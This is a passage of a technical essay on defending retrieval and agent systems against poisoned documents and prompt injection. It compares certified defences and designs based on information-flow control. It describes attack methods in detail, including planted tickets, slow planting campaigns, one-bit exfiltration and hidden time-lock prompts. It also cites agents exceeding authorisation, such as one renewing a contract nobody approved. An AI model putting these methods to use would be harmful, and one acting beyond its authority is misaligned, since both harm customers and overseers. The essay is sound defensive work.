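As long as k' is 1 or 2, the results in the table hold whether the hostile passages are fluent or meaningless, carry instructions or false statements, and come from a first attempt or from a year of rehearsal on a perfect copy. The chance p that one attempt produces a wrong answer is therefore exactly zero for this question, and so is the chance of at least one success in any number of attempts. A measured success rate cannot prove that p is zero, however many tests it is based on. But the claim applies only to this question, these genuine passages, this model and this value of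 k'. It also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which is why Xiang and colleagues had it choose the most probable token every time.

### One page a week

If the attacker adds one well-ranked page every week and leaves the earlier ones in place, the rows of the table correspond to weeks. The certificate holds for two weeks and fails in the third, and in the fourth the system answers "K2". This happens even though the attacker writes every page in the same way and learns nothing from the replies.

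You can't see this in the replies, which are correct in the first two weeks, but the votes behind them change. If all the hostile pages vote K, Everest's margin falls from 5 before the attack to 3, then 2, then 0. A company that uses such a defence should log the margin as well as the answer, and investigate any question on which the margin keeps shrinking.

The attacker's progress also depends on how soon the company removes planted pages. If a new page appears every seven days and each stays in the index for 14 days or less, no more than two are ever in place at once, and the certificate for this question holds indefinitely. If each page stays for 15 days, three are sometimes in place at once. The limit k' therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the exposure window, namely that the attacker's planting rate multiplied by each document's survival time does not exceed the number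 the proof allows.

The customer in the support assistant's threat model is much faster than this attacker and can file five tickets a day. If three of them rank in the top ten for the same question, the certificate fails after one night. The intruder in a partner's account may need only one manual, because k' counts passages and one manual can supply several.

An attacker can even undermine a certificate by planting pages before the company computes it. Suppose the attacker controls the fourth-ranked passage but has so far let it give the correct answer. The company counts it as genuine and certifies the question for two hostile passages. The attacker then injects two passages and changes the fourth to answer K2, which leaves Everest and K2 tied at five votes each. The proof was correct, but the company had allowed for two hostile passages and the attacker controlled three.

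### Does a good search engine keep the number small?

Xiang and colleagues concentrate on one hostile passage in ten because they consider it realistic for web search. They argue that the search engine is trustworthy and that an attacker is unlikely to compromise all of the top websites. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this argument by pointing out that search engines have been developing defences against ranking manipulation for more than two decades. An attacker has to beat those defences before a planted document can reach the language model.

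This argument is reasonable for popular questions on the open web, where getting three pages into the top ten for "highest mountain" means displacing some of the most cited pages. It is much weaker for the support assistant, whose retriever ignores authorship, and for questions that few documents in the corpus address, such as the one about the seal on a discontinued pump. It is easiest for an attacker to get documents retrieved for such questions, and each one also matters most there.

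RobustRAG's settings show why its protection weakens when few retrieved passages yield an answer. In the short-answer tests, it kept a keyword that appeared in at least a fifth of the answers other than "I don't know", and never required more than three answers. With ten such answers, a keyword needs to appear in two, so a single hostile passage can't introduce a new one. With five, it needs to appear in only one, so an attacker can use a single hostile passage to put any word in front of the model.

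The useful genuine passages must also outnumber the hostile ones. When Xiang and colleagues made five of the ten passages hostile, certified accuracy fell to zero, as they expected. Their method also needs several passages that can each answer the question alone. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that real retrievers rarely return enough such passages. This objection is probably right for a company's private documents, which tend to explain a procedure once, whereas a news event may appear on dozens of sites.

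Useful passages can also go out of date without any attack. Suppose the company moves its returns department, and nine old documents give the old address while one new document gives the correct one. A majority vote then returns the old address, and the more documents there are with that address, the longer the vote takes to change. The company has to withdraw old documents as carefully as it adds new ones.

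### Counting sources instead of documents

Giving each source a single vote, however many documents it supplies, would make k' harder to raise. The system could take the best passage from each source and continue down the ranking until it has passages from ten sources. The limit k' would then apply to hostile sources. An attacker who owns one website would still have one vote after publishing a page every week for a year.

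For this to work, the system must limit how many passages each source can contribute before it selects the top ten. If it counted votes by source only afterwards, one site could fill nine of the ten places, leaving only one genuine passage to count against it.

The company would also lose genuine votes. Suppose the seven passages that name Everest come from three sources, the two that name K2 come from one, and no other source covers the subject. Everest now leads by three votes to one. The top ten has empty places, so hostile sources push nothing out, but a lead of two withstands only one of them. The company had a guarantee against two hostile pages and now has one against a single hostile source with any number of pages. This protects it clearly better against a patient attacker who has only one website.

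It helps less against an attacker who can easily obtain new identities. If each customer account counts as a source, someone with five accounts has five votes. Treating all customer tickets as one source would solve this, but would ignore agreement between customers who really are independent. Domains, partner contracts and staff accounts are harder to obtain, so each is a better unit for counting. Even then, sources that copy from each other aren't independent. Ten websites that reproduce one manufacturer's leaflet will repeat its mistakes, and an intruder who changes the leaflet may eventually change all ten.

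For some questions, the company shouldn't hold a vote. Its own policy determines the correct refund address, no matter how many manuals, tickets and web pages state another. If the company let only a named policy document answer this question, k' would be irrelevant as long as outsiders couldn't edit that document.

### Which questions the certificate covers

The 38% on RealtimeQA is an average over questions that nobody chose with an attack in mind. An attacker who picked among them at random would be bound to fail on 38% of attempts, but one who can choose will pick from the other 62%, where the certificate guarantees nothing. A high certified accuracy therefore protects users with typical questions much better than it protects the company against someone looking for a vulnerable question.

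The attacker can't run the certification program on the company's corpus, but may not need to. Subjects with few documents are the most likely to lack a certificate, and anyone can guess from a product catalogue which subjects those are. A customer can also ask the assistant about a subject and count the documents cited in the reply.

A company can reduce this problem by certifying its own questions, starting with those where a wrong answer would be expensive. It needs a correct answer to each question, which the program uses to score replies, and a set of passages it believes are genuine. The assistant can't certify a live question as it arrives, because nobody has yet marked the correct answer or confirmed which passages are genuine.

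Each certificate lasts only until one of the ten passages or the language model changes. If the assistant has 500 certified questions and re-indexes nightly, the company should recompute the certificate for every question whose top ten has changed. It could also watch for questions that lose their certificates several nights in a row, since a gradual campaign would cause this.

### Correct answers and harmful actions

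RobustRAG guarantees the quality of an answer, as scored by the function M. M could score anything about a reply, but in the question-answering tests it returned 1 whenever the text contained the correct answer. A reply that gave the customer the genuine refund address followed by a false one would therefore count as correct. To rule out such replies, a company would have to write a stricter M and compute its certificates again.

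No scoring function for replies covers what the assistant does before the reply is finished. In RobustRAG, the model reads each passage in a separate call, including the hostile one. If the model has access to the mail tool during these calls, the hostile passage can make the model send an e-mail before the vote. The customer still reads a correct answer, because the other nine passages outvote the hostile one. The system must therefore withhold all tools from the separate calls, and any tool call after the vote needs its own guarantee.

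The certificate doesn't cover secrecy either. It can guarantee that "Everest" will appear in the reply, but the reply could still include another customer's order number. These gaps are in the certified property itself, so they exist from the first day. They matter more over time because companies tend to give an assistant more tools and data after certifying its answers.

### When better wording can break the premise

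RobustRAG makes no assumption about the text of hostile passages. Several later defences do make such assumptions, to gain accuracy. Shen and colleagues also begin by having the model answer from each document separately. A second model, trained for natural language inference (deciding whether one statement supports or contradicts another), then compares every pair of answers. The program selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and gives the full text of those documents to the language model. If sets tie for largest, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

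In the mountain example with three hostile pages, five documents would support Everest and five would support K2, so rank would decide between them. If one of the attacker's pages ranks first, K2 wins. Shen and colleagues treat rank as evidence of reliability, while Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on it because attackers can manipulate it. The first view is plausible for a web search engine that weighs authority. The second is safer for a retriever that compares embeddings, because an attacker can write text to rank well.

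If the second model never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are hostile, the selected set contains exactly the genuine documents. The proof assumes that genuine documents never contradict each other, so it doesn't apply to the mountain example, where two of them name K2.

A second theorem allows the model to make some mistakes when it judges whether answers contradict each other. It covers up to k/5 hostile documents among k retrieved, and shows that the chance of selecting a hostile one shrinks rapidly as k grows. But the permitted error rates are low. With 15 documents, three of them hostile, and a middling value of the theorem's free parameter (μ = 1/4), the model may report a false contradiction between two genuine answers in only about 2% of cases, and may miss a contradiction with a hostile answer in just under 25%. The 2% limit becomes stricter as the number of documents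 grows. The model that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure something slightly different, but the scores give little reason to assume that the model stays within the theorem's limits.

Shen and colleagues rely on simulations for ten documents, with error rates of 5% for genuine pairs and 20% or 40% for pairs with a hostile answer. The method almost always excluded hostile documents until there were about three of them.

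Both the theorem and the simulations treat each error as independent. But an attacker who can keep trying may find a phrasing that the second model doesn't recognise as a contradiction, and that phrasing may fool it in every comparison at once. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack on an answer has to contradict the genuine documents to achieve anything. That is true of a false address, but a planted passage could give the right address and also carry an instruction to send an e-mail. Its answer wouldn't contradict the genuine documents, and the program would pass the passage's full text to the model.

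Checking every possible set takes too long for large numbers of documents, so Shen and colleagues also propose sampling. The program draws 20 pairs of documents, favouring those with higher reliability scores, answers from each pair and compares the answers. In their worked example, hostile documents hold 10% of the total weight, and the answer is robust with a probability of at least 97.86%, provided that the comparison step never fails. With the weights from their experiments, one hostile document at rank 1 holds almost exactly that share. By the same formula, the guarantee falls to about 62% if the top two documents are hostile and about 3% if the top three are. If the top four are hostile, there is no guarantee. The decline would be steeper for niche questions, where Shen and colleagues expect the weight to be concentrated on the first few documents.

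The method did well in tests, though against a much weaker attack. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, it answered 76% of RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack and 70% when the top-ranked document carried a prompt injection. Ordinary RAG fell from 77% to 49%. In the main tests, the attacker controlled one document. Shen and colleagues also tested the sampling method with up to 40% of the documents hostile. Accuracy declined gradually, but they placed the hostile documents at the bottom of the ranking, where the method gives them the least weight.

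*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a defence that depends on the wording of planted text in another way. It runs the question through a separate model, first alone and then with each document, and records how each document changes that model's internal state. Genuine documents tend to shift the state in similar directions, so the defence discards the outliers. Quan and colleagues prove that it keeps a majority-sized set of documents with no planted ones if fewer than half of all the documents are planted, the genuine ones agree closely, and every planted document is far enough from every genuine one.

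The last condition is that optimising the text can't erase the trace that a false claim leaves. Quan and colleagues state this in their introduction, but their proof assumes it, as they acknowledge in a remark on the theorem. They also assume that the attacker, even an adaptive one who knows the whole method, can't query the separate model or see which documents the filter removed. A customer of the support assistant could get some of this information by planting tickets and noting which claims or citations appear in replies. The separate model can be any openly available one, so the customer could also run several candidates on their own computer.

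### Proofs about embeddings and fragments

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that holds for any text but concerns embeddings rather than answers. The program forms every subset of a fixed size from the retrieved texts and computes an embedding for each subset. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of these embeddings and contains more than half of them. The language model receives a weighted average of the texts in the subset at the ball's centre.

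This works only if most subsets contain no hostile text. With K retrieved texts, ε of them hostile, and subsets of n, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K. The main tests used eight texts and subsets of three, which gives 56 subsets. One hostile text leaves 35 of them clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. The limit is therefore one hostile text in eight, and the attacker who adds a page a week exceeds it in the second week. With 12 texts, the limit rises to two.

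Tan and colleagues prove that, within the limit, an attack can move the selected embedding by no more than a certain angle. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the average bound under *PoisonedRAG* was 1.23. Their definition of distance implies that the unit is the radian, which would make the bound about 70 degrees. Embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so a bound of that size permits a large change of meaning. A tighter bound might not help with the refund page, because a genuine and a false procedure that differ in one e-mail address would have almost identical embeddings.

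The defence protected better in tests than the proof guarantees. On MS MARCO with the small model Vicuna-7B, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded 1% of the time against the defence, compared with 33% against ordinary RAG. Tan and colleagues say their defence is mainly meant for planted false texts, not prompt injection, so neither the proof nor the 1% result should reassure a company worried about hijacked tool calls.

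RAGPart acts earlier, on the ranking. It splits each document into fragments, embeds each one, and averages different combinations of the embeddings. If an attacker has added a trigger to one part of a document, averaging dilutes the trigger's effect. The system searches with every combination and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

The idea comes from defences with a proof that applies when most combinations contain no poisoned fragment. With five fragments combined in pairs, one poisoned fragment leaves six of the ten combinations clean, and two leave three. But Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that the guarantee no longer holds once the system returns several documents, because a hostile document can appear often enough without ever ranking first. Returning a single document would restore the guarantee but make the system much less useful. Their proof that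 averaging embeddings has an advantage over joining the fragments' text only compares two designs.

The condition also depends on how many fragments within one document are poisoned. It suits an attacker who inserts a few strange tokens into ordinary text, as in the tests. A customer who writes the entire ticket can make every fragment resemble the question. The attack by Nie and colleagues already comes close to this by making each passage of a planted document work on its own.

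### A number of hostile passages that changes

None of these proofs describes how k' changes from one night to the next. RADAR, by Chen and colleagues, at least takes the change into account. It uses a model to produce an answer from each document, scores how far the answers support or contradict each other, and represents the documents as points in a network. Weighted links connect each document to "keep" and "discard" and connect similar documents to each other. A standard algorithm, minimum cut, then separates the documents to keep from those to discard by cutting the links with the lowest total weight.

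At every step after the first, the network also contains the previous answer. Its link to "keep" grows stronger if new documents support it and weaker if they don't. Let π be the share of support that the answer had at the previous step and L the support it has now. The strength of the link is

πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

If π is 0.8 and L is 0.7, the strength is 0.90. If many hostile pages arrive at once and cut L to 0.3, the strength falls only to 0.63. A sudden attack therefore has to overcome the memory of yesterday's answer as well as today's genuine documents.

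The same mechanism could help the attacker. Once a false answer has won, it becomes the remembered one, and genuine documents have to overcome it. The memory also reaches back only one step, because the system computes π afresh from the latest documents. An attacker who adds one page a week would shift both numbers slowly instead of causing a conflict between them. Chen and colleagues don't report testing such a campaign, so this is an inference from the formula.

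Chen and colleagues describe their solution as exact, meaning that the algorithm finds the best division of the network for the given scores. This doesn't guarantee that the documents on the "keep" side are genuine. The evidence that they are comes from experiments. Chen and colleagues collected 500 questions whose correct answers change over time, with the top 50 web pages at each date, and added hostile documents. The table shows results for a hostile document at rank 1, when the older defences also received all documents from earlier dates.

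| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, prompt injection | Attack success, prompt injection | Accuracy, false statements | Attack success, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 70.8% | 12.4% | 87.0% | 25.7% | 53.2% |
| RobustRAG | 67.5% | 61.3% | 18.6% | 45.0% | 34.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.6% | 53.6% | 42.7% | 53.9% | 27.5% |
| RADAR | 74.0% | 63.6% | 17.9% | 63.6% | 17.5% |

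RobustRAG has the strongest proof of the four, yet planted falsehoods succeeded against it about a third of the time. This is consistent with the proof, because the older documents still contained answers that had since become wrong, hostile documents from earlier dates could accumulate, and many of the questions probably had no certificate. But it shows that a certificate from a fixed corpus predicts little about a changing one. The comparison also favours RADAR, because its competitors were designed for a single date and Chen and colleagues chose how to adapt them.

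The RADAR evaluation also included an attack in which the planted text leads the model to a deliberately ambiguous answer, such as "A or B", to avoid an obvious contradiction. RADAR's results hardly changed, which is encouraging, but the attack was prepared in advance and wasn't adjusted based on the system's replies.

The defences differ most in what their authors have proved and in what an attacker could gain by rewriting a planted text:

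| Defence | Source | Proven result | Limit on hostile text | Possible gain from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Xiang and colleagues | Minimum answer quality for a given question | k' passages, depending on the question | None within the limit |
| ReliabilityRAG | Shen and colleagues | High probability of selecting only genuine documents | A fifth of the documents, or just under half if contradiction tests are perfect | Contradictions that the second model misses |
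| RAGSentinel | Quan and colleagues | Selected documents include no planted ones | Just under half of the documents | Planted text that resembles genuine text to the separate model |
| PRA-RAG | Tan and colleagues | Maximum shift of an embedding | Most subsets must be clean | A wrong answer within the permitted shift |
| RAGPart | Pathmanathan and colleagues | None for the version that returns several documents | Few poisoned fragments per document | A document that ranks well in every fragment |
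| RADAR | Chen and colleagues | Best division of the network, but no limit on attacks | None stated | Better support scores |

Xiang and colleagues suggest reducing the number of hostile passages during retrieval, before RobustRAG combines the answers. RAGPart, a cap on each source and quick removal of planted pages could all do this, and a company can use more than one of them. None comes with a proof that k' will stay at 2, so the company would still have to count the hostile passages it finds in the top ten over several months. If it ever finds three for one question, a certificate for two no longer describes its system.

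## Guarantees that limit what the system may do

A company may never know how many hostile passages reach the model, but it can limit what the model can do after reading them. If the mail software writes only to the address in a customer's account record, hostile passages can't redirect an e-mail, however many the model reads. The argument for limiting the model this way has three premises: models don't reliably separate instructions from data, no known filter catches every injection, and an attacker with enough time will find a text that gets through. If all three hold, the system must be designed to stay safe even after an attacker has deceived the model.

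### How well the premises hold up

The first premise has the most support, because a language model receives everything as one stream of tokens. Current remedies try to detect injections, train models to put instructions ahead of data, or mark data as data. David C prefers deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary software outside the model that restricts what the system can do. Without them, a company should expect an injection to do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The support assistant could then do only what a customer could do while it reads that customer's ticket.

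David C warns that there are infinitely many ways for an attacker to rephrase a sentence that a filter blocks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. To catch these attacks, a filter has to recognise a lie, often without the context it needs. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an e-mail that read like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the assistant already had permission to submit an employee's details. It worked in 50% of tests.

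The third premise rests on experience. Adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 published defences discussed earlier, and developers keep finding new attacks on their own products. For the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI trained an automated attacker that can try a text on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text before the real attempt. In one attack it found, a planted e-mail caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concludes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

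The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful, citing the clean browser results for Claude Opus 5 described earlier. But some attacks on the same model succeeded in Gray Swan's more general test, and Anthropic warns users of its browser extension that "inherent risks" remain despite its classifiers. Nobody has proved that repeated attacks will eventually succeed against every model, and some models may never be breached. But the argument holds as long as the company can't tell in advance which ones those are.

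### What the theorem on filters assumes

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) supports the premise about filters with a mathematical result. The result applies to a filter that can query a model during training but can't see its parameters, and that must let nearly all innocent prompts through. For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model M' and a source of hostile prompts that make M' produce harmful output. No such filter can tell the hostile prompts from the innocent ones if it runs much faster than M'.

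The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which a sender can create quickly but a recipient can open only after a long computation. In the original version, the recipient has to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by N, a product of two large primes:

x → x² → x⁴ → ... → x^(2^t) (mod N)

The sender knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut, while everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the steps one after another. The attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the random wording choices that any innocent prompt contains. M' runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't.

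The theorem proves only that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues accept that theirs is contrived. An ordinary assistant doesn't look for puzzles hidden in the wording of a ticket, so the customer can't use the construction against it. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that a company with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would have to ask who checks the filter. They also point out that flaws that looked artificial have led to real losses, as when an attacker stole over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The result rules out a general method for filtering every model from outside, but a good filter might still work for one particular model.

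A second theorem covers filters on a model's output, even those that run longer than the model, but it holds only where harm is difficult to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Limits on actions depend on that exception. For example, software can easily compare an e-mail's recipient with the address in an account record, though it may be unable to judge whether the e-mail is wise.

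### CaMeL: a plan that comes before the documents

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two language models, one with privileges and one without:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program that carries out the request.
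2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables, and the privileged model never sees their contents.
3. When the program needs to make sense of outside text, for example to summarise it, it calls a quarantined model that has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter records which earlier values each new value depends on, and checks every tool call against the company's policy before making it.

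A plan for an out-of-office reply would contain a call that sets the reply but none that writes to the chief executive. The planted e-mail could spoil the text of the reply but couldn't add a call that sends a resignation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means that trusted information alone determines the plan and the system makes no tool call outside it. Untrusted text may still influence which branch of the plan the program takes.

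The policy in step 4 is necessary because a fixed plan can still move the wrong data. If the plan sends a summary to "the address given in the procedure", whoever wrote the procedure chooses the recipient.

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering, Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. In October 2026 they published a test with newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinating agent and ran 949 attack cases for each model and set-up. They set no policies, so the results reflect the effect of the fixed plan alone.

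| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks in this benchmark are fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL protects GPT-5.5 or how either would fare against an attacker who keeps revising the planted text. Zero successes in 949 cases is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. CaMeL's mechanism is a stronger reason to trust the design, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

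The few attacks that succeeded when each agent used CaMeL show where the mechanism can fail. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but its program pasted the summary containing it into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so it also e-mailed the data to an outside address. Each agent followed its own plan, but the notification agent had based its plan partly on untrusted text.

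Multi-CaMeL, their extension, prevents this by giving agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which keeps its labels and is hidden from the model that writes the receiving agent's plan. In an earlier experiment by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o ran an attacker's code far more often when several agents shared the work. A company that splits its support assistant into several agents should therefore check the hand-overs between them first.

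### FIDES: labels that follow every value

The interpreter can enforce a policy only if it has a record of where each value came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two provenance labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

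When the system combines two pieces of data, it labels the result with the restrictions of both. Anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES also hides untrusted results in variables, but passes trusted ones directly to the planning model. If the planning model needs information from a hidden text, a quarantined model can provide it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may let the planning model act on such an answer, because a single bit cannot contain an instruction.

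Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes with the checks on. Costa and colleagues discounted such results when the policy allowed the action, when it had blocked the action, or when the attack changed only some text. But an attacker who wants to plant a false refund address may only need to change text.

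They also labelled a field as untrusted whenever the benchmark contained an attack on it. The zero result therefore shows that the software enforces its labels. A company has no list of future attacks, so it has to work out the labels from who can write to each field.

### A planted ticket that asks for customer data

The customer with the damaged pump asks the support assistant to e-mail the order details together with an explanation of how to get a refund. An attacker has planted a ticket stating that order records for refund claims must now go to a new address, and the retriever returns it. The privileged model writes the plan from the customer's request alone:

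1. Look up the signed-in customer's account and order.
2. Search the corpus for the refund procedure.
3. Have the quarantined model write a reply from the order and the retrieved passages.
4. E-mail the reply to the address in the account record.

The interpreter attaches these labels:

| Value | Origin | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address in the account record | Account system | Trusted | This customer, support staff |
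| Order details | Order system | Trusted | This customer, support staff |
| New address in the planted ticket | Customer tickets | Untrusted | All customers, support staff |
| Reply | Order details and retrieved passages | Untrusted | This customer, support staff |

The company has two rules for e-mail. The recipient's address must be trusted, and everyone who receives the message must be allowed to read its text.

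The ticket may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no mail tool, and step 4 takes the recipient from the account record. The ticket could change the recipient only if the privileged model wrote an unsafe plan, for instance one that takes the recipient from the retrieved procedure. The program would then try to send the reply to the new address, but the first rule would block the call because the address is labeled "untrusted". The second rule would also block it because the new address's owner isn't on the reply's list of readers.

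In symbols, the software allows a message with recipient r and text m only if

I(r) = trusted and A(r) ⊆ S(m)

where I(r) is the integrity label of the address, A(r) the set of people who read mail there, S(m) the set of people who may read the text, and ⊆ means that everyone in the first set is also in the second. The attacker chooses the wording of the ticket, but wording doesn't appear in this condition. Whatever the ticket contains, an address taken from it is untrusted.

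An attacker therefore has zero probability of redirecting the message, regardless of the number of attempts. The thousandth version of the ticket, refined over months of feedback, carries the same label as the first. The number of hostile passages that reach the top ten also makes no difference, whereas a certificate for an answer fails once that number exceeds k'.

The guarantee depends on the software around the model. Every label must be correct, the interpreter must never drop one, and every route out of the system must pass through the check. If the chat window loads images from any web address, as in EchoLeak, data can leave without an e-mail being sent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the use of Python for plans, because features such as exceptions make it hard to guarantee where information flows, and proposes a simpler, purpose-built language. A patient attacker will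 look for such mistakes, but they are ordinary bugs that an engineer can find and fix, unlike a model's susceptibility to injected instructions.

Costa and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy, but the support assistant's users are the company's customers, and one of them is the attacker. If the software trusted whatever a customer typed, the attacker could ask for someone else's order and give an address. The company therefore has to take the customer's identity from the login and restrict the lookup in step 1 to that account, regardless of what the customer types.

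### Simpler rules for the same purpose

A company without a special interpreter can apply the idea more roughly. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their designs restrict each agent to a narrower range of tasks.

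Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes outsiders' text, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can send data out or change something. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for a leak, adding sensitive systems to the second and any power to change something to the third.

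The support assistant has all three. The company could remove the first by letting the assistant read only text that staff have written, or the second by taking away its access to customers' records. The company could also restrict the third by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. The e-mail rules in the example restrict the third.

The count is easy to apply in a design meeting, but it doesn't cover every harm. An assistant with no private data could still e-mail a false refund address to everyone who asks. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in replies and describes this as a lower-consequence outcome, but in the refund case the misinformation costs customers money.

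OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a human support worker. A firm expects some customers to mislead its staff about refunds, so its software limits how much any employee can pay out. ChatGPT has a comparable check on outgoing data called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. When it detects this, it blocks the transfer or asks the user. OpenAI uses Safe Url in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the Deep Research tool, but gives no success rate and doesn't claim to have proved that it works.

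OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, suggests asking what the most serious thing is that an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision. The two e-mail rules prevent the support assistant from sending a customer's order to a stranger, so the worst e-mail it can send is a misleading message to the right customer.

### What the attacker can still do

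Both rules allow the assistant to send a misleading message, which may be all the attacker wants. The reply in step 3 goes to the correct customer, who is allowed to read it, but it may still contain the false refund address. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case in which a planted e-mail makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The company could require the text of every message to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't use tickets or web pages in its replies. A more practical rule is to have software insert refund addresses from the company's policy document and remove any others.

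The attacker can also misuse actions that the policy permits. Suppose the assistant may refund up to $50 per account per day without approval. If a planted document makes such refunds look justified, the assistant can issue them without breaking any rule, and a customer with five accounts could collect $22,500 over 90 days. Limits on single actions should therefore come with limits on totals. Costa and colleagues note that their system could easily keep a history of calls and check rules against it.

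Small leaks add up in the same way. FIDES tracks data that the system copies, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too many useful actions. Under one possible plan, the quarantined model reads a new ticket beside another customer's record and decides whether to send the ticket's author an acknowledgement. A planted instruction could make that decision depend on one bit of the record. A ten-digit account number contains about 34 bits, so at five tickets a day the attacker could read it in a week. Nobody has tested this attack on FIDES. A company can avoid the risk by never showing the model a ticket together with an unrelated customer's record.

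Policies can contain mistakes too. OpenAI's guide gives the hypothetical example of an invoice-processing agent that renews an expiring subscription so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. Labels can also be wrong. If the company labels partner manuals as trusted because it has contracts with the partners, the intruder in a partner's account can write text that passes the first e-mail rule without any clever wording. Only the second rule then protects the order details.

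Labels can also disappear when the assistant saves text to memory, and the next session then treats the planted address as the company's own information. Meta's rule has the same weakness because it counts properties within a session, and a saved note can carry hostile text into a session that seems to contain none. Storing labels with each note would solve this and help with rollback, but the assistant could then hardly use some notes in a reply. For example, a note based on three customers' cases would be untrusted, and none of the three would be allowed to see it.

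### When people approve by habit

When a rule blocks a legitimate action, a company will be tempted to let a person approve the exception. Costa and colleagues warn that such requests cause confirmation fatigue and give attackers someone to deceive. Meta notes that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. OpenAI advises users to pause at each confirmation and check what the agent is about to share. That is reasonable when requests are rare, but less realistic for an employee who sees two hundred a day, nearly all of them harmless.

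Human approval also makes repeated attempts useful to the attacker again. If an employee can override the rule on recipients and approves 5% of hostile requests, the attacker's chance per attempt is 5% instead of zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 14 requests and reaches 99% after 90. The 5% may rise over time as approving requests becomes a habit, though none of these sources measures by how much.

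The company can keep approval requests rare by reserving them for cases that no rule can decide. Each request should show the recipient's address and where it came from, since an employee learns more from "this address comes from a ticket filed yesterday" than from "send e-mail?". If requests for the same address repeat, the system should alert someone other than that employee. As OpenAI points out, approving the final message doesn't undo the agent's earlier access to sensitive records, which may leak by another permitted route.

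### Do strict rules leave a useful assistant?

These guarantees considerably reduce how many tasks agents complete. This table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when not under attack, according to Costa and colleagues.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
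| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

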